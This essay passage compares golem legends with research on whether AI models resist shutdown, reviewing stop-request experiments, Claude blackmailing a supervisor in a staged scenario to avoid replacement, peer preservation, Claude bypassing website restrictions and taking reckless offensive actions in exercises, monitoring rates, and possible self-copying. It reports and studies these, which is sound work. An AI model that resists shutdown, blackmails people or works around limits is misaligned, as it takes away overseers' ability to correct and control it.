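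Thorstad also argues that the remedies reduce performance. Suppose an agent can collect a coin worth 2 in a short run, or press the delay button and collect one worth 4. An ordinary agent presses the button and gets 4, while a perfectly neutral one presses it half the time and averages 3. If the second coin is worth 100, the averages are 100 and 51, yet both agents get full marks for usefulness, because each run is scored only against others of the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the total value of coins would be closer to the ordinary meaning of "usefulness". But the agent can get the bigger coin only by delaying its own shutdown, which is the behaviour they are trying to remove. How much the loss matters depends on how often useful work requires a system to extend its own run.

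I think Thorstad is right that the numerical example is a warning and not a forecast.

Even so, his argument doesn't make the golem more like AI. The golem has no appetite to overcome, unlike his dog, which has one and yields when asked. Experiments can partly settle which description fits current systems. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) found that none of seven models complied in every scenario, and that some cited unfinished work.

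### A servant that can talk

Mitch Marcus, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, describes a different mismatch in Reconstructing Judaism's *ChatGPT Is the Opposite of the Golem*. He writes that the golem could think but not speak, while ChatGPT speaks but cannot think. The golem had "truth" on its forehead, whereas a language model works with the probabilities of words, whether or not the resulting statement is true. When Marcus asked ChatGPT for his biography in 2023, it got his field right but invented a doctorate from Stanford and a first job in Texas.

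The claim about thinking is out of date. Marcus argued that a program that predicts the next word can't reason, and would have little chance of solving a word problem about stolen apples unless its training text contained many similar problems. Models now solve such problems easily, along with far harder mathematics, so predicting words turned out to be compatible with reasoning.

The contrast between a mute servant and a talking one still holds, and it matters for the second requirement. Arnold's golem can't talk its master out of erasing the letter. Carey and Everitt give the example of a highly capable chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends with it. The chatbot could avoid ever having to disobey by steering the conversation so that the person never asks to stop. Muteness prevents the golem from lying about its height, but it also makes it hard for the golem to warn anyone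 about it.

Marcus says that language models have no intentions, and that users deceive themselves by assuming that fluent text comes from someone who means it. Even if he is right, a false answer could persuade somebody to leave a system running. *Corrigibility* forbids attempts to deceive, a rule that would be hard to apply to a system without intentions. Carey and Everitt avoid this problem by looking at behaviour and its effects, including whether the human still asks for a shutdown when one is needed.

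### Golems that refuse

Golems that resist are mostly modern. In *The Golem and the Limits of Artifice*, Rubin (2013) finds that golems in older sources are rarely dangerous, and that golems that escape their masters and cause destruction appear mainly in the twentieth century. He traces the change partly to Grimm, although Grimm's golem bends down when told to. His other examples, a film and a play, give the golem a motive or a new master.

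In the 1920 film *The Golem: How He Came into the World*, by Paul Wegener and Carl Boese, the golem's motive comes from a demon, Astaroth. Loew gets the life-giving word from Astaroth and puts it in an amulet on the golem's chest. When the golem starts behaving erratically, Loew manages to remove the amulet, and only then reads that Astaroth will possess the golem and turn it on its creators. His jealous assistant puts the amulet back, and the golem throws a man off a roof and sets fire to the house. After Loew drives Astaroth out, the golem becomes gentle and picks up a little girl, who switches it off by removing the amulet out of curiosity.

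H. Leivick's Yiddish play *The Golem* (1921) gives the golem feelings. Its spirit begs Rabbi Loew not to create it. When Loew abandons it, the golem rampages through Prague, kills several Jews, and promises to stop only if he stays with it forever. He agrees, and then takes its life. This golem wants company and at first did not want to exist, so its violence has little to do with self-preservation.

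Isaac Bashevis Singer's *The Golem* appeared in Yiddish in 1969 and in English in 1982. According to the Kirkus review of the English edition, the golem saves a banker from a false charge and then refuses to bend down to let the rabbi erase the holy name from its forehead. The rabbi has lost his power over it by giving in to his wife and using it for a charitable but unauthorised purpose. Singer has to make the golem disobedient to reverse the scene with the boots.

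David Wisniewski's picture book *Golem* (1996) makes a smaller change to the legend. The golem protects the Jews of Prague, but everyday happenings increasingly distract it from its work, and it is unwilling when Loew returns it to clay. In Thornley's terms, the old golem was only indifferent between staying alive and returning to clay, so a little interest in the world is enough to make it prefer staying alive.

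All four authors had to add something to make a golem resist or rebel, mostly something human or supernatural, such as loneliness, a demon or an interest in life. A golem can be dangerous without any such addition, since Arnold's kills its master while obeying him. The robot sent to fetch coffee needs no addition even to resist, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is dead.

A short story posted on an online forum in July 2026 comes closer to that robot. It returns to Elijah of Chełm, whose golem in this version can speak and keeps asking what its duty is. Told to guard the town, it kills a child for pushing another child, and the rabbi finds that it has followed every order. The golem also grows, so the story combines literal obedience with growth, which the older tales keep apart. When the rabbi asks it to pick up a book, it keeps its head high, and when he asks it to take off his boots,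 it kneels with its back to him, so he cannot reach the letter either time. He then tells it that its duty is to kneel for a blessing. The golem needs a duty more than anything else, so it kneels. He reaches the letter, and the clay buries him.

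## Do AI systems resist being switched off, and could one act stop them?

Researchers have now told AI systems to stop work tens of thousands of times and counted how often they stopped. The counts matter to the analogy because a system can fail to stop for different reasons. It may be protecting something, which no golem does in the older tales, or it may be following an earlier order too literally, like the golem that kept pouring water until the kitchen flooded.

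### The unfinished maths problems

In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group, gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. Thorstad, who reviews the results, reports that the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time and went on to answer more problems.

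Resistance rates varied greatly with the wording. When the user's instructions told the models to comply with a shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the instructions said to stop even if this interfered with its task. Its rate fell to 2% only when the instructions gave stopping priority over everything else.

A team at Google DeepMind suspected that the models didn't know which instruction took priority. Their paper, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, describes a similar but stricter test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which counted any delay as a failure. With no advance warning, Gemini allowed immediate shutdown in only 7% of 1,000 runs. The figure rose to 84% when the team warned Gemini in the instructions that a shutdown might come and that it must comply. It reached 100% when they added that stopping mattered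 more than the maths, and stayed there even when they told Gemini that a newer model would replace it. The same wording worked every time on o3 and o4-mini.

Gemini's written reasoning supports this explanation. Whenever Gemini failed to comply after the advance warning, its reasoning mentioned finishing its main task or saving its progress. In 89% of those failures, the reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. The team concluded that the test shows a risk of accidents from unclear instructions and gives little evidence that models value their own survival.

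Palisade did not accept that this fully explained the resistance. According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, Palisade tried stricter instructions and still found some resistance, which in Grok 4 rose from 93% to 97%. That is hard to reconcile with the 2% in Thorstad's account. The figures most likely come from different versions of the test, since Palisade also varied whether the order came from the user or from the developer's standing instructions. If so, the placement of an order can matter as much as its wording. Palisade thought the resistance probably came from training by trial and error, which may have taught some models to put finishing a task ahead of following instructions.

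Both groups explain the resistance mainly by the unfinished task, so their views are closer than the headlines about a "survival drive" suggest. They differ on the remedy. If the instructions are at fault, a user can fix the problem by adding a clearer sentence, but a habit learned in training may return wherever that sentence is missing.

A commenter on Google DeepMind's post raised a harder objection, that perfect obedience to a clear order doesn't prove a system has nothing to protect. Suppose a system values finishing its problems at 10, obeying a clear order to stop at 12, and obeying an order that it isn't sure takes priority at 6. It obeys the clear order and ignores the vague one, but its stake in finishing is the same both times. One of the researchers replied that any such stake in this test came from the task the model had been given, and that the test was no evidence of a general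 tendency to self-preservation.

In the team's control experiment, the order to stop came after the models had submitted their answers, and all three complied every time. This counts against a wish to survive for its own sake, but it fits both a golem that follows orders too literally and a robot that resists shutdown because it can't fetch the coffee if it is dead.

### Newer models, and who is asking

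The most recent results, from October 2026, show much lower rates. Biyani and colleagues took recordings of AI agents doing software work, inserted a request to stop at various points, and noted what a model did next. They tested six wordings of the request on seven models, in 63,000 trials. The models could check a digital signature to see whether the request came from an authorised operator. They failed to stop in 0.8% of trials on bug-fixing tasks, 3.6% on command-line tasks, and 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers. The test differs too much from Palisade's to credit the whole drop to better models.

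Biyani and colleagues also ran the benchmark tasks without the signature check. In another test, they planted stop requests in files the agent was reading, where it should ignore them. The table shows the results for command-line tasks.

| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Wrongly stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
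| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without the check, a model that stops readily for its operator tends to stop for a stranger too. The golem's letter has the same weakness, since anyone who can reach the forehead can erase it. Some failures to stop are therefore a kind of caution. On the command-line tasks, 39% of noncompliant responses described the request as suspicious.

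Caution doesn't explain all the failures. In the sessions with real developers, 61% of the failures came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine. In about a quarter of the failures in those sessions, the model wrote that the task came first. In others it wrote that it had nearly finished. One request included a warning that the agent had used 95% of its token budget, its allowance of text, and an instruction to stop immediately. Kimi treated this as a reason to hurry: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget." This is close to literal obedience, but to the original task rather than the order to stop.

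Biyani and colleagues do not list survival among the main reasons, although 8% to 17% of the failures fall into a mixed "other" group. The reasons are also incomplete evidence of motive, because the model gave none in about half of the failures on bug-fixing tasks, and a stated reason may not be the real one.

The larger gap is that the models had no way to affect whether the request arrived, so an agent inclined to persuade its operator never to ask could still have scored perfectly. The tests also covered only software tasks and goals supplied by a user.

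### Signs of something to protect

Some tests do suggest motives beyond the task. In a fictional scenario that Thorstad describes, Anthropic's model Claude learned from emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) says that Claude Opus 4 strongly preferred to argue for its continued existence by ethical means, but behaved badly when the scenario left it no ethical option. It argued for itself especially when its replacement did not share its values, which confusion about a maths problem can't explain.

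Anthropic later traced the blackmail to online text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. The company says it has removed the behaviour from newer models. On this account, the model was playing a part it had read about, rather than obeying an order literally or acting on a real wish to live. Modern stories about golems that fight back must be a tiny share of such text, but they would encourage the same behaviour.

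Fortune (2026) reports on University of California research into "peer preservation", in which models acted to keep other models running. The researchers suggest that the models may have learned a tendency to protect others from human writing, or may be generally averse to harming other agents. Anthropic also describes simulations in which a model went against a user's instructions for its own reasons, such as protecting another model. Nothing in the older golem tales resembles this. The AI scenarios were staged, however, and a model may act differently if it suspects that.

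Models' behavior on real systems looks more like overzealous work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude acted on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most of them it worked around a restriction instead of stopping, and in some it submitted a sensitive form that it should not have. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the company has cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Arnold's Polish householders similarly did not let the golem leave the house.

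These cases are only indirect evidence about shutdown, because they involve restrictions rather than orders to shut down. They do suggest that Claude sometimes treats a limit as another obstacle to finishing a task. Anthropic reached a similar view of some more serious incidents earlier in 2026, in which Claude took offensive actions against real systems during cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic says the models never departed from the exercises they had been given, never tried to hide what they had done, and in some cases tried to stop.

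Security Affairs' *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* reports that Anthropic calls part of this behaviour "recklessness", meaning a willingness to cause harm while single-mindedly pursuing an assigned task. When Anthropic replayed the same scenarios, the rate of severely harmful actions fell from 82% to 31–33% in newer models. In one replay, the model stopped only when researchers told it plainly that it had no authorisation.

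The evidence suggests that current AI systems that fail to stop are more like a golem following orders too literally than a creature defending its life. Most failures to stop involve a task someone assigned, and they usually become rarer when the order to stop is clear and the model can check who gave it. This doesn't refute the theory that goals lead to resistance, since that theory doesn't require a wish to live. The robot sent for coffee would resist being switched off because it couldn't then fetch the coffee.

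A test could separate the explanations by giving the model a clear, verified order to stop and a chance to influence whether the order arrives, both during a task and after one. A model that resisted with nothing left to finish would be protecting something besides its work. If it resisted only during a task, however clear the order, the coffee robot would be the better analogy. The golem would fit better if a clear order always worked. Google DeepMind's control experiment covers a small part of this test, with three models that are now old.

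### One body, many copies

The shutdown tests measure whether a model cooperates with being stopped. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can also end the program without that cooperation, whatever the model's motives, which is closer to the rabbi erasing the letter.

Even there, a person seldom intervenes. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on figures that Anthropic released in September, reports that AI agents inside the company made more than a billion decisions in August. Monitoring software blocked about one in 47,000 of them, or more than 20,000 in the month. Other software flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look and passes roughly 50 of those to a person.

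Qwen 3.8 27B, which most often failed to stop in the command-line tests, is an open-weight model, so anyone may download the learned numbers that make it up. At two bytes each, these roughly 27 billion numbers take up 54 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Its developer, the Chinese company Alibaba, can switch off the copies on its own machines, but only the people running the other copies can switch those off.

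Erasing one letter is enough to stop a golem because it has only one body. An AI model's weights are more like the permutations of letters that the Rhineland pietists recited over the soil, since anyone who learns them can make another golem, even after the first is destroyed. The letter on Elijah's golem also rose out of reach a little more each day, whereas a developer that publishes weights loses control of them on the day of release, by its own choice.

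### Who makes it grow

AI models, unlike Arnold's golem, do not grow by themselves, so their growth also depends on people's decisions. This difference is shrinking because AI systems now do much of the work of building their successors. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their research and development AI does.

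IT之家 reports that Anthropic estimates Claude led about 26% of that work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task means doing most of it from a general instruction while people supervise. Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, but did none of it entirely on its own.

Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude then studied how staff and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. These ratings could easily be far off, because the company used its own model to grade that model's contribution, but only a very large error could account for a rise from 1% to 26%.

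The evidence so far favours the view that developers choose this growth. Anthropic expects its figures to change if companies agree to slow down, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has urged. A golem's growth does not depend on any such agreement. An actual slowdown would be the best test. If companies agreed to one and capabilities levelled off, that would show people still control the growth. If AI systems instead kept improving their successors without anyone assigning the work, Arnold's picture would fit.

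### Retired, but not dust

Retiring an AI model is usually less final than returning a golem to clay. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of every model it uses heavily in-house, for at least as long as the company exists. Storing the weights costs little and lets the company bring a model back. Anthropic gives four reasons for concern about retiring models: some have misbehaved in tests when faced with replacement, some users value a particular model, researchers still have things to learn from old ones, and, "most speculatively", models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally.

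Anthropic also interviews models before it retires them and records their preferences, without promising to act on them. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that the company retired Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users, and gave it a newsletter after it asked for somewhere to share its reflections. Anthropic has not committed to doing the same for other models, because each additional model it keeps available adds to the cost.

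Keeping a retired model's weights is closer to the weekly pause that Weisel's Rabbi Loew gives his golem than to Elijah's heap of clay. Nobody in Weisel's tale revives the remains in the Prague attic. The rabbis also need no such precaution. Anthropic keeps the weights partly so that models will find retirement less of a threat, which makes sense only if a model may act as though it had something to lose.

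The promise of safe storage seems better suited to the blackmail scenario than to the maths problems. It might reassure a model that resists shutdown because it wants to go on existing, but it doesn't help one that resists because it hasn't finished its current task. Most of the evidence from shutdown tests concerns unfinished tasks.

The evidence supports the golem comparison for a model that stays on its developer's machines, at least on whether one act could stop it temporarily. It goes against the comparison for a model whose weights have been published. A developer could test the first case by withdrawing a heavily used model at short notice, timing how long every running copy took to stop, and recording what broke. The equivalent test for a published model would be a recall that reached nearly all the copies, and it is hard to see how anyone would carry one out.

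The distinction between the two cases may not last. Anthropic says its experiments suggest that small models may be able to copy themselves onto household devices such as smart ovens within months. If a model on a developer's servers could do this without permission, keeping the weights private would no longer ensure that the developer could stop it with one act.
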